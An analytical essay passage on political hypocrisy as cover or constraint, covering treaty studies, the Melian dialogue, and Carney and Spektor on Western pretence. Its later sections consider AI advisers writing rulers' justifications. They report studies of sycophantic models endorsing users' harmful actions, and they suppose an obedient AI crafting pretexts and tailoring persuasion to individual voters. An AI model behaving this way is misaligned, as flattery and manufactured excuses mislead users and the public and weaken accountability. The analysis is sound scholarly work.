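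Conservatives reacted in much the same way. They watched a clip in which the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson claimed that illegal immigrants commit far more violent crime than citizens, then decided whether to post in favour of deporting all illegal immigrants from Mexico. About 64 per cent posted when they had the excuse, compared with 47 per cent when they did not. With the excuse, the share of readers who denied the posters the bonus fell from 80 per cent to about 73 per cent.

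The researchers' model explains why. A person's satisfaction from speaking out is

*β*(*w* + *t*) − *γ*(*T* − *m*)

where *w* is how much good she expects the policy to do, *t* is her personal taste for it, which may include prejudice, *T* is what the audience guesses her taste to be, and *m* is the average taste in the population. *β* and *γ* are how much she cares about expressing herself and about her reputation. Suppose expressing her view is worth 6 to her and *γ* is 0.8. If the audience places her 10 points above average, speaking costs her 8, so she keeps quiet. If a published study gives her another possible motive and the audience places her only 6 points above average, the cost is 4.8 and she speaks.

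The effect can then reinforce itself. Once moderate people start to speak, the typical speaker really is less extreme, so the audience has less reason to suspect any given speaker, and more people join in. Extremists also benefit, because they are harder to pick out.

This directly challenges Elster's imperfection constraint, in which a speaker escapes suspicion by asking for less than he wants. In these experiments, people escaped some suspicion without changing their demand, because the campaign they supported was the same in both versions. A ruler might likewise cite a security report and then take everything he originally wanted. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that prominent politicians are especially good at supplying such reasons, since anyone can claim to have come across a president's remarks on television without looking for them.

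But a reason doesn't always provide cover. One that comes from a source only bigots read would mark the speaker as a bigot, so it might do the speaker more harm than silence. This is close to Elster's point that a principle can be too convenient. Most readers in the immigration experiment punished the writer whether or not the writer gave an excuse. Cover can also help people say something reasonable that they were afraid to say. At the time of the policing experiment, only a quarter of Democrats privately wanted to cut police funding, so the stigma was keeping a majority quiet.

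Audiences may also judge a reason more carefully when the request is larger. Bursztyn and colleagues mention a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and two colleagues asked people waiting at a photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When the request was to copy five pages, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, and 93 per cent agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When it was to copy 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42 per cent agreed when the person gave a real one, being in a rush. A ruler might therefore get by with almost any reason for a small demand, but people who stand to lose their land will probably want a better one.

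### Vagueness, monitoring and critics

A vague principle seems likely to serve as cover, because nobody can show that the speaker has broken it. *Business and Human Rights Regulation After the UN Guiding Principles* reports that companies' voluntary promises to respect human rights have had little effect on how they do business, partly because managers struggle to find indicators of whether the promises are being kept. But precision alone is not enough to make a principle a constraint. The Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, yet it had one of the strongest associations with repression in the 2005 study. OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?*, a reply to the legal scholar Eric Posner's attack on human-rights law, points out that constitutions are as vague as treaties. Some constitutions restrain governments anyway, because courts decide what the vague phrases mean and officials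 obey the courts.

Monitoring has also disappointed its supporters. Monitors can expose a breach, but they rely on others to penalize it. An optional addition to the treaty on civil and political rights lets individual victims complain to a UN committee. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found in 2007 that repressive states that accepted it did not behave detectably better over the next 15 years. Later research has linked regular reporting to the treaty bodies with improvements, though governments that report diligently may have already been willing to improve.

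The evidence is strongest for the role of independent critics, though it is less clear than the "paradox" suggests. The 2005 study estimated the effects of treaties and of links to international organisations separately, so it did not test whether critics accomplish more when they have a promise to quote. The 2007 study did, and found that across all states, ratifying the treaty on civil and political rights was associated with more repression where there were few non-governmental organisations and less where there were many. Because the published figures are rounded, the turning point can only be put at roughly 450 organisations. Whether a promise serves as cover or constraint therefore appears to depend on how many organisations are there to use it.

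Among states that were repressive when they ratified, the pattern was weaker and the researchers did not consider it reliable. It did not appear at all for the torture convention. A government can also control the number of critics it faces by closing organisations or refusing to register them. Countries with many organisations may be less repressive simply because their governments already tolerate opposition.

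### Can cover turn into constraint later?

Defenders of hypocrisy can reply that these studies stop too soon. Leopold's promises and the Helsinki agreement both looked like successful cover for years. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* similarly argues that a gap between what a company says about social responsibility and what it does can push it to improve. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2019) also consider timing in *Timely hypocrisy?*, and a firm that has not yet kept its word does differ from one that never will.

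Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988, after 15 years in which its agents had tortured tens of thousands of people. Ten years later British police arrested Pinochet in London at the request of a Spanish judge. The House of Lords ruled in 1999 that he had no immunity from extradition for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. That ruling excluded most of the charges, and the British government sent him home in 2000 because of his health. Courts applied the convention to him only after he had given up power and travelled abroad, so the case is better evidence that a promise can be used against a ruler after he leaves power than that it restrains him while he rules.

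A reply that appeals to the future may also be impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that the promise has not constrained anyone yet. Testing it requires fixing a period in advance and comparing governments that made a promise with similar ones that made none. The reply would be weakened if the governments that made no promise reformed just as often, if records of the reforms showed that nobody had cited the promise, or if critics could have won the same concessions by appealing to ordinary decency.

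The 2007 study comes closest to such a test. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui thought any learning might come unevenly, so they checked repressive states at every interval from one to 15 years after ratification. They found no reliable improvement at any of them. The 2022 review also counts against the reply, since studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found larger ones than studies that started from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal process does.

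Neither result rules out that a few promises may eventually matter a great deal. If one repressive government in 20 were held to its word within 15 years, the average would barely change, and these estimates are too imprecise to detect the difference. Finding out would require tracing what became of every ratification, including those nobody ever quoted. But even at that rate, a ruler who signed for appearances would very probably not be held to the promise in that time.

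## What is lost when the powerful stop justifying themselves?

A government that signs a treaty for show still accepts that others may judge it by the treaty. The Athenians would not accept even that when they sent an army to the island of Melos in 416 BC. Spartans had colonised Melos, but its people had tried to stay out of the war between Sparta and Athens. In the dialogue the historian Thucydides wrote about the meeting that followed, the Athenian envoys say that they won't make fine speeches about having earned their empire by defeating Persia, and they tell the Melians not to plead that they have done Athens no wrong. They say that justice matters only between equals, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must.

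The Melians therefore had to appeal to Athens's own interest. They argued that everyone, including the Athenians, gains if people in danger can ask for fair treatment, since the Athenians could expect terrible revenge if they ever fell. They also warned that other neutral cities would turn against Athens. The envoys replied that the cities Athens already ruled would see mercy as weakness. Melos refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children.

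Thucydides was in exile at the time and probably composed much of the Melian dialogue himself. But in his account, the Melian leaders would not let the Athenian envoys address the people, so the envoys spoke privately to a few men who could do nothing to them. Like Kant's irresistible ruler, they could announce their purpose without endangering it. In his account of Sparta's debate over going to war sixteen years earlier, Athenian envoys spoke at length about their city's services against Persia because they had an audience worth persuading.

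When Athens surrendered to Sparta in 404 BC, some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy the city. According to the Greek historian Xenophon, the Spartans refused because Athens had served Greece well at its time of greatest danger. They may really have wanted a counterweight to Thebes, but the reason they gave was the one the Athenian envoys at Melos had declined to use.

### Useful hypocrisy and the leaks

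After Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden leaked large numbers of secret American documents, Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore warned that the United States was losing its ability to be hypocritical, in an essay reproduced in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013). They argued that American power depends partly on other countries accepting it as legitimate, so officials have to profess liberal principles that they can't always follow. Allies had mostly overlooked this hypocrisy because they benefited from open trade and American protection, they feared that public criticism would make Washington more selfish, and Washington could punish them for complaining.

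Most of what the leaks revealed did not surprise experts. The leaks mattered because they made official proof public, which made it harder for other governments to pretend not to know. The United States would then have to bring its words and its conduct closer together. It could do this by admitting that it acted in its own interests, but Farrell and Finnemore thought other countries would follow its example and decades of cooperation might unravel, so they recommended that it behave better instead.

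Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation, an American think tank, doubted that exposing US hypocrisy would change much. In an exchange republished in *More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell, 2014), he pointed out that no ally had abandoned the United States over torture or the invasion of Iraq. He quoted Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, as saying that other countries work with Washington out of self-interest, whether or not they like or trust it. Farrell and Finnemore replied that angry citizens could force governments to react even when their leaders would rather not. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, had reduced contact with Washington after learning that American spies had targeted the state oil company.

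Later events support Cohen on most points. Rousseff visited Washington in 2015. Farrell and Finnemore had also written that the leaks had forced the United States to stop shaming China for hacking, and that nobody would accept its distinction between stealing commercial secrets and ordinary espionage. But American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies in May 2014, and the next year China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly agreed to a version of that distinction. Farrell and Finnemore were more accurate about Europe, where critics could go to court. In October 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, in a case that an Austrian campaigner brought because of Snowden's disclosures.

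### Leverage for weaker states

Matias Spektor, a Brazilian scholar of international relations, accepted in Foreign Affairs (2023) that Western countries were often hypocritical and that this bred distrust. But he argued that a government that makes excuses for breaking a principle concedes that the principle matters, and weaker countries can then demand that it do better. He credited criticism of hypocrisy with helping to end the slave trade and to establish norms against intervention. He thought China attracted fewer accusations of hypocrisy partly because it had said less about how the world should be run.

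Spektor also noticed that the critics were selective. India protested for decades that the United States would not lead the world towards nuclear disarmament, then fell quiet after securing its own nuclear agreement in 2005. War on the Rocks (2024) similarly objects that people who complain about hypocrisy assume an audience that takes no part in world politics. The governments that judge the United States also want things from it, which weakens them as judges, though Elster required only that some of the audience care about the principle, not that the audience be disinterested.

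### Carney's sign in the window

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, took a harsher view of pretence in a speech to the World Economic Forum in January 2026. According to the organiser's transcript (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*), he recalled a greengrocer described in 1978 by Václav Havel, then a dissident in communist Czechoslovakia. The greengrocer puts a sign in his window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" Neither he nor anyone else believes it, but displaying it keeps him out of trouble. The system survives because all the other shopkeepers do the same.

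Carney said that Canada had behaved like the greengrocer. It had praised a rules-based international order while knowing that the strongest countries exempted themselves when it suited them, and that international law was applied more or less strictly depending on who was accused. Canada kept quiet because American power also provided open sea lanes and a stable financial system. Carney told countries to take their signs down because he thought this bargain no longer worked now that great powers were using trade and finance to coerce others.

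The comparison is imperfect, because Havel's greengrocer risked losing his job and his children's chance of higher education, whereas Canada had done well out of the arrangement. Elster and Spektor also defend the pretence of powerful people who claim to act on principle, while Carney was describing the pretence of an audience that, like the greengrocer, acts as if it believes them. If the audience never objects, the powerful can be hypocrites without consequence. Carney's confession helps to explain why American hypocrisy restrained so little, because the countries best placed to complain had reasons not to.

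Havel wanted the greengrocer to stop lying, but he also saw a use for official pretence. In the same essay, *The Power of the Powerless*, he argued that a regime that has to pretend to obey its own laws must respond somehow when citizens demand that it really obey them. He therefore wanted dissidents to take the government's false claims literally, and Charter 77, which he helped to found, relied on this strategy.

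Carney also wanted to keep the principles. He wanted countries like his to apply the same standards to allies and rivals, and to become less vulnerable to retaliation so that they could do this.

### A power that claims no principle

Nine days later, Spektor (2026) replied to Carney in the magazine Foreign Affairs with *The World Will Come to Miss Western Hypocrisy*. He argues that the United States under Donald Trump has largely stopped justifying its foreign policy in moral terms, and that critics lose their leverage as a result. They can call Trump crude or selfish, but they can't accuse him of betraying a principle he never claimed. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Amoral American Power, with Professor Matias Spektor* (2026), he contrasts Trump with George W. Bush, whom critics could attack over torture at Abu Ghraib prison because he had defended the Iraq war as a fight for freedom.

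Some people prefer Trump's bluntness. Celso Amorim, a senior Brazilian diplomat whom Spektor quotes, says that with Trump there is "no hypocrisy", only naked truth, so countries can negotiate without illusions. Spektor accepts that the old order was never as principled as it claimed, but he thinks weak countries do badly when they can only negotiate.

His main example is Brazil. In the early 2000s it complained to the World Trade Organization that American cotton subsidies broke trade rules, and it won. When Trump imposed tariffs on Brazil in 2025 because its courts were prosecuting his ally Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil moved closer to China and hinted that it might use its rare-earth minerals in bargaining, instead of relying on trade law. Trump relented after American companies complained.

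The cotton case involved more leverage than this contrast suggests. The United States resisted for years after losing, and it offered a settlement only in 2010, when Brazil had permission to retaliate and was preparing to do so. Even then, it mostly paid Brazilian cotton growers while continuing to subsidise its own. The shared rules helped by giving Brazil a right to retaliate that other countries recognised, but Brazil also needed the means to do it.

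Spektor's other examples of American restraint are also mixed. He credits pressure on the United States to live up to its ideals for the Church Committee's 1975 investigation of the intelligence agencies and for tighter rules on drone strikes. But the committee belonged to the US Senate, which, unlike foreign critics, could demand documents and change the law. And the need to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq did not prevent it.

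Spektor also overstates how completely the Trump administration has stopped giving reasons. He writes that Trump did not contest the International Criminal Court's legal authority when he imposed sanctions on it in February 2025, but in the order Trump asserted that the court had no jurisdiction over the United States or Israel. In his order imposing tariffs on Brazil, he accused its government of censorship and human-rights abuses. Trump can be frank in interviews, but the emergency powers he used for these orders require him to declare a threat, and the people the orders harm can sue. His administration still gives reasons where judges may ask for them. These reasons may be pretexts, but Brazil can dispute them and ask why the United States does not apply them to its friends.

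### Countercharges

Accusing someone of hypocrisy doesn't always make them behave better. The accuser may be trying to excuse his own conduct. Drezner, in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, thinks the war in Gaza made it much easier for people abroad to point out American double standards. A brief by the Munich Security Conference quotes Indonesia's president-elect complaining that Western governments "have one set of principles for Ukraine and another for the Palestinians". His complaint could be a plea to protect Palestinians too, or a reason not to help Ukraine.

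In 2021, two political scientists tested how such charges affect Americans by giving 2,452 adults invented news reports set in 2027. In one scenario, a foreign government had secretly given $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it was mistreating refugees. In both, the United States condemned the behaviour and promised to punish it. Depending on the version, the foreign government then refused to comment, denied the accusation, or replied that the United States had done wrong too. In the last case, the report added that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the American wrongdoing.

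When the countercharge cited a similar, recent act by the United States, approval of the American criticism fell by 18 percentage points compared with no comment, and support for sanctions fell by 10. Citing similar acts from decades earlier reduced approval by 13 points and support for sanctions by 9. An unrelated charge, about torture, reduced approval by 7 points and had no clear effect on support for sanctions. The effects were similar whether the charge came from Russia or Germany, so a government does not need a good reputation for this tactic to work.

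In a follow-up with 3,200 people, the US government could reply to the charge of hypocrisy. None of its replies helped in the election story, but in the refugee story, admitting the problem and pointing to reforms recovered 11 points of approval. This gives some support to Spektor's advice that governments should respond to such a charge by announcing what they will change.

The experiments show that hypocrisy can damage the audience as well as the speaker. People become less willing to punish others for something once they learn that their own government has done it too, and a standard can't restrain governments if nobody will enforce it. But the respondents read about invented events and had nothing at stake. The experiments also didn't include a government that openly said it was acting from self-interest, so they can't show whether frankness would do more or less harm than hypocrisy.

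### Autocrats who keep up appearances

Some dictators advertise their brutality, while others try to look like democrats. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) uses data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62 per cent presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent of those who took power in the 1970s to 16 per cent of the 2000s group.

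Over the same period, dictators adopted more of the forms of democracy. Only 14 per cent of the 1970s group first came to office through an election, compared with 56 per cent of the 2000s group. In 1975 almost half of non-democracies had no elected legislature, but by 2015 more than two-thirds had one in which other parties held at least a few seats.

Guriev and Treisman think that these rulers survive by convincing the public that they are competent and public-spirited. Open violence would spoil that image, so they use less violence and hide what they do use. Francisco Franco of Spain had a special sentence for executions he wanted reported in the newspapers. Later autocrats preferred to prosecute opponents for ordinary but embarrassing crimes, in one case illegal elk hunting. After the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore told China's premier that he had once ended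 a student sit-in by cutting off the water and electricity.

If this explanation is right, pretence has saved many lives, though it has not made these rulers give up power. Accusations that governments harassed opposition candidates became more common as elections spread. The arrangement resembles organized hypocrisy, since the elections satisfy foreigners and voters while the ruler controls the result. It differs from Elster's mechanism because a ruler who hides a killing isn't defending it with a principle that might limit the next one.

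The fall in violence has other possible causes. Guriev and Treisman themselves emphasise rising education, which makes crude repression less effective, and they mention foreign ties, the human-rights movement and the decline of ideologies that justified killing enemies. New surveillance technology lets police stop troublemakers early. A secure ruler may also find it easier to hold elections and to avoid killing people. Better monitoring can't explain the decline, since it should have made recent dictators look worse, but some killings may be missing from the count because rulers hid them.

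The data end in 2015, and governments that keep up appearances can later stop. Vladimir Putin's Russia was one of the main examples of the softer model, but after invading Ukraine in 2022, it introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army.

### Why give up a disguise?

When a ruler drops a pretence, that may be a sign that it had been restraining him, because he would do better to keep one that required no sacrifice. Suppose a powerful state gains 50 from cooperation that it would lose by being openly selfish, and forgoes 30 by avoiding acts that it could not defend. It is 20 better off pretending. It will stop if the cooperation becomes worth less than 30 to it, or if critics hold it to its word so strictly that it has to forgo more than 50. In either case, the pretence restrained the state until the state dropped it.

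This reasoning fails if frankness brings rewards of its own. The Athenians wanted their subjects to fear them, and some voters like to hear a president say he puts their country first. If frankness were worth 60 to the state, the state would give up even a pretence that had never been a burden.

A better test is whether conduct changes when the justifications stop. Greenland offers a rough comparison. In 1946 Harry Truman's administration privately offered Denmark $100 million for the island. Denmark would not sell, and the United States settled for military bases. In January 2026 Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European allies with tariffs for opposing his attempt to acquire it. American conduct became more aggressive, which suggests the older restraint had mattered. But Truman also needed Denmark in the new Atlantic alliance a few years later, and a president who cares less about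 allies will probably speak and act more harshly towards them. The change in conduct may therefore have the same cause as the change in language.

The restraint was also weak because the speaker could end it. Other countries could only give him more to lose by doing so. Carney said that Canada had signed 12 trade and security deals on four continents in six months, and Spektor reports that Germany and Brazil are also reducing their dependence on the United States. Such changes take years, and Carney conceded that great powers can act alone "for now".

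## What changes when an AI writes the justification?

A ruler who still needs voters, courts or allies has something to lose by being openly selfish, whoever writes his speeches, but an AI adviser changes how easily he can avoid looking selfish. Human lawyers and speechwriters are slow and expensive, and they can later testify about what he asked them to do. In the earlier example, a ruler wanted a policy worth 100 to him but could not defend it, so he settled for one worth 70 that he could defend with a principle, P. If an obedient AI adviser can find him a better principle, or a good excuse for breaking P, he may no longer have to settle for the second policy, although his critics can use AI too.

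### A closer fit

Suppose the adviser finds the ruler a respectable justification for the policy that is worth 95 to him. The ruler now gives up 5 instead of 30, and the people who would have gained from his concession lose most of it.

A simple model shows roughly how much searching this takes. Suppose each principle that his society respects would justify a policy worth anywhere from 0 to 100 to him, with every value equally likely. If he can choose among *n* unrelated principles, the best policy he can justify is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. That is about 67 with two principles, 95 with 19, and 99 with 99. Most of the gain comes from the first few principles, so a president with a large legal staff may already have it. A cheap AI adviser would make more difference to a mayor or a company director who used to think up his own excuses.

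The closer fit may still make listeners so suspicious that the milder policy is the better choice. The adviser could try to reduce their suspicion by suggesting a concession that looks large but gives up little of what he wants. It could also find a published study for him to cite as his reason for changing his mind, an excuse that led some readers in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments to judge less harshly.

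AI systems are good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

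Much of this advantage came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A ruler might therefore gain a lot from AI in long written exchanges but much less in a timed debate, although the experiments tested only text.

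Nobody else joined the conversation to argue the other side, and the persuaders had no visible stake in the policies they defended. A ruler defending his own tax cut faces suspicion that the persuaders did not. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can argue well for a policy, but they did not test whether it can make a self-interested speaker look impartial.

### Distinctions on demand

The ruler also faces cases where P forbids something he wants. In the example, such an act was worth 50 to him, and breaking P would lose him 60 if the audience noticed and cared, which had probability *q*. If *q* is 0.9, his expected loss is 54 and he keeps P. If the adviser then finds a plausible reason why P does not apply to this case, and this lowers *q* to 0.6, the ruler's expected loss falls to 36 and he is 14 better off breaking P.

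People have always found such distinctions, as Neblo's farmer did for his ethanol subsidy. An AI adviser could find them faster, and could also look for conflicts before the ruler commits to P. The ruler might ask it to list every situation in the next ten years in which P would be inconvenient, then to reword P so that he could do what he wanted in each. That would weaken the consistency constraint, which relies on rulers failing to foresee when their principles will get in their way.

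AI also makes it practical to justify a policy to each person separately. A ruler's chatbot could talk to a million voters and give each the reason most likely to persuade them. Elster's mechanism depends on a statement that many people can quote, but these voters wouldn't know what the others had heard, so they couldn't easily hold the ruler to any of it.

The adviser's answer may also depend on how the ruler phrases his request. Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, asked ChatGPT how to convince one's parents to buy a new smartphone. It suggested tactics such as stressing practical benefits and choosing the right moment, and offered to write the speech. It did not ask why the user wanted the phone or raise any reason against buying it. When they asked instead whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it replied that this depended on factors such as the child's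 maturity and the family's finances. This is a single example from April 2025, but a minister who asks for help defending a decision might likewise never hear the case against it.

Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a well-written reason for a decision may have nothing to do with why it was made. Wang distinguishes predicting what someone will choose, writing a plausible reason for the choice, and identifying what actually produced it. Language models are good at the first two, but that isn't evidence that they can do the third. A model could predict a choice from statistical patterns and then attach a convincing story to it. Wang is discussing models that psychologists use to study human decisions, and the paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. The point applies even more clearly to a ruler's adviser, since the ruler has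 asked for a convincing story.

One check Wang suggests is to change or withhold the decision and see whether the explanation still fits. A critic could adapt this by giving a model the ruler's facts and asking it to defend the opposite decision. If the second defence is as good as the first, the public learns little from the ruler's reasons about why he chose as he did. If it is much worse, as a defence of lead pipes probably would be, the reasons he gave may be good even if they are not his own.

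Models that make choices themselves may also choose differently if they have to give reasons first. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three small models answer survey questions about affordable housing. When a model wrote a brief explanation before choosing, between 20.6 and 35.3 per cent of its answers, depending on the model, differed from those it gave without one. Each answer came from a separate run with some randomness, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

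### When good writing means less

When a speaker gave a careful justification for a policy, listeners could also infer that he had put in some effort and, usually, that competent people had been willing to help him. Once anyone can produce such a justification with AI in seconds, listeners can no longer infer that effort or help from it.

A similar change has happened in job applications. A cover letter written for a particular job used to take effort, so employers could treat it as a sign of a good worker. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when the freelance work site Freelancer.com gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters. These workers' letters matched the job posts more closely. But the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent, and it fell further among experienced employers. Employers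 relied more on workers' job histories.

Galdin (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a simulated market to estimate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often than before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

The comparison with politics is only partly right. An employer reads a cover letter to judge the applicant's ability, which she cannot see directly. A citizen who hears an argument about lead in drinking water can check the argument, and its quality does not depend on who wrote it. When text is easy to produce, a justification should therefore become less useful for learning about the speaker than for learning about the policy.

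Listeners might instead conclude that all official reasons are worthless and react to every policy in the same way. Suppose they impose a sanction of 40 on the ruler whatever he does. The indefensible policy is then worth 60 to him and the defensible one only 30, so he chooses the indefensible one. An audience restrains him only if it treats him better when he has a good case, so a thoroughly cynical public can fail to restrain him, just as a gullible one can.

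If citizens instead behaved like the employers, they would rely less on a ruler's speeches and more on his record. This is roughly what Markovits recommends, and it might leave them better informed than before. It would not help much with new rulers, who have no record.

### Critics can search the record

A ruler who has made 1,000 public statements has given his critics 499,500 pairs to compare. No newspaper could check them all by hand, but a language model could search them for likely contradictions and leave a journalist to read the most promising ones. Each version of a justification that he publishes for a different audience adds more pairs. His adviser can run the same search before he speaks, but that can't undo what he has already said.

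Better searching raises *q*. Suppose that without AI, critics would catch the ruler breaking P 60% of the time, and the audience would always care. His expected loss is 36, so he breaks P. If AI lets critics catch him 95% of the time, his expected loss rises to 57, and he keeps P.

But *q* is the chance that the audience both notices the breach and cares about it, and searching improves only the chance that it notices. Suppose the critics are certain to find the breach, but the adviser's distinction satisfies the audience four times in ten. Then better software cannot raise *q* above 0.6, and the ruler breaks P unless the penalty is larger.

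The balance therefore depends mainly on whether someone with power over the ruler can judge his excuses and punish a breach. A judge has to read both sides and decide whether a distinction makes sense, while voters may hear a fluent accusation and an equally fluent denial and believe whichever comes from their own party. Critics who use AI could make this worse by producing so many trivial charges of inconsistency that people stop listening to the serious ones.

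It also depends on what critics can search. In the census case, officials left a trail by asking other departments for a reason. An AI adviser could have supplied one without those requests. But a log of what officials typed to the adviser would be excellent evidence of their motives, if the law required them to keep it and a court could obtain it.

### AI-written reasons in the US government

American agencies have begun to use AI to write regulations, including the reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter told employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Legal and policy experts usually do this work, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government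 Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The department's general counsel said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes to produce, and that he wanted rules that were "good enough".

According to one employee, the presenter dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". The preamble is the part of a regulation that explains why the agency is acting, and judges read it when someone challenges the rule. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a formal proposal but seemed to be missing the text of the regulation.

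ProPublica relied on department records and six employees. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes other agencies developing tools to sort public comments on proposed rules, and a Treasury Department tool that can draft regulatory documents and identify regulations to repeal.

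This evidence suggests that some officials regard the reasons for a rule as filler to add after they have decided, as one would expect if reasons did not restrain them. It does not show that an agency has used AI to disguise a motive. Speed also matters because, although critics could use AI to review drafts as quickly as agencies produce them, a court would still need months to hear each case.

Carelessness could also cause trouble for the agencies, because the *Chenery* rule bars them from offering new reasons in court. An agency that publishes a preamble nobody has checked may have to defend an argument it never considered. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. According to a post on Notice & Comment, an administrative-law blog, an agency would have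 to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results and why it trusts them. Otherwise, the post argues, approving the output of a tool known to make mistakes would be "arbitrary and capricious", the standard phrase for a decision that a court should overturn.

A challenger first has to know that an agency used AI. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, makes this point in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies do not say which rules they wrote with AI, and readers often cannot tell. Dooling thinks the presumption of regularity was easier to accept when people could assume that agencies wrote their own rules, and that AI "undermines it completely". She accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately help with rulemaking, but thinks people should make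 the policy decisions.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) explains why hidden authorship might not bother the public. It cites research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when officials give them reasons they can understand. Abiri, a legal scholar, wants the law to require such reasons and to give people who dispute a decision an impartial review. The review is essential because an agency could win acceptance with a clear, polite explanation written by a machine that had no part in the decision. It is harder to satisfy a reviewer with a well-written explanation if the reviewer can examine the facts of the case and change the result.

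### A flattering adviser

AI may also affect what the ruler himself believes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed their users' actions, on average, 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, including deceiving people and forging a signature.

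Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a conflict. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system rather than a person did not make it significantly less effective.

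These were mostly minor quarrels, and the experiments measured people's intentions, not whether they apologised. The models included GPT-4o and others that have since had successors. But the results fit the earlier evidence that people who look for arguments for their own side become more confident in it. A ruler with a flattering adviser would have less need to pretend he was acting for the public good, because he would soon believe it.

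Flattery is less useful for deceiving other people. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. Someone choosing a public justification needs to consider other people's points of view. If a flattering adviser assures the ruler that nobody will object to the policy worth 95, and listeners then find it too convenient, he may end up worse off than if he had chosen the one worth 70. The public also loses the concession that the milder policy would have brought.

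A ruler would do better with a candid adviser, but he may not choose one. Participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality, trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. A ruler can also surround himself with human flatterers, but AI gives people without courtiers the same experience.

### What the adviser's own rules could add

Human helpers can restrain a ruler by refusing to help. AI developers could try to preserve some of this restraint by training their models to refuse certain requests or to argue with the person making them.

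Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution points out that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. Claude is therefore supposed to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether those involved are acting openly. The constitution forbids Claude outright from helping with the most extreme attempts to seize control.

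Writing a justification is a harder case because the constitution's honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. Claude may therefore write a persuasive essay for a view it does not hold. It may not write a speech defending an emergency decree if it recognises the speech as part of an illegitimate seizure of power. But if the decree looks like ordinary politics, the honesty rules do not stop Claude from writing reasons that the ruler does not believe.

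The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used. It says that the company's models should never be used for persecution or mass surveillance, and that the company will not allow their use for large-scale manipulation. An update in August 2026 dealt with false premises, among other topics, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). That guidance could matter if a ruler asked for a speech about an emergency that had not happened. But these principles are aimed at harm and manipulation, and an accurate, well-argued speech defending a selfish policy need not involve either.

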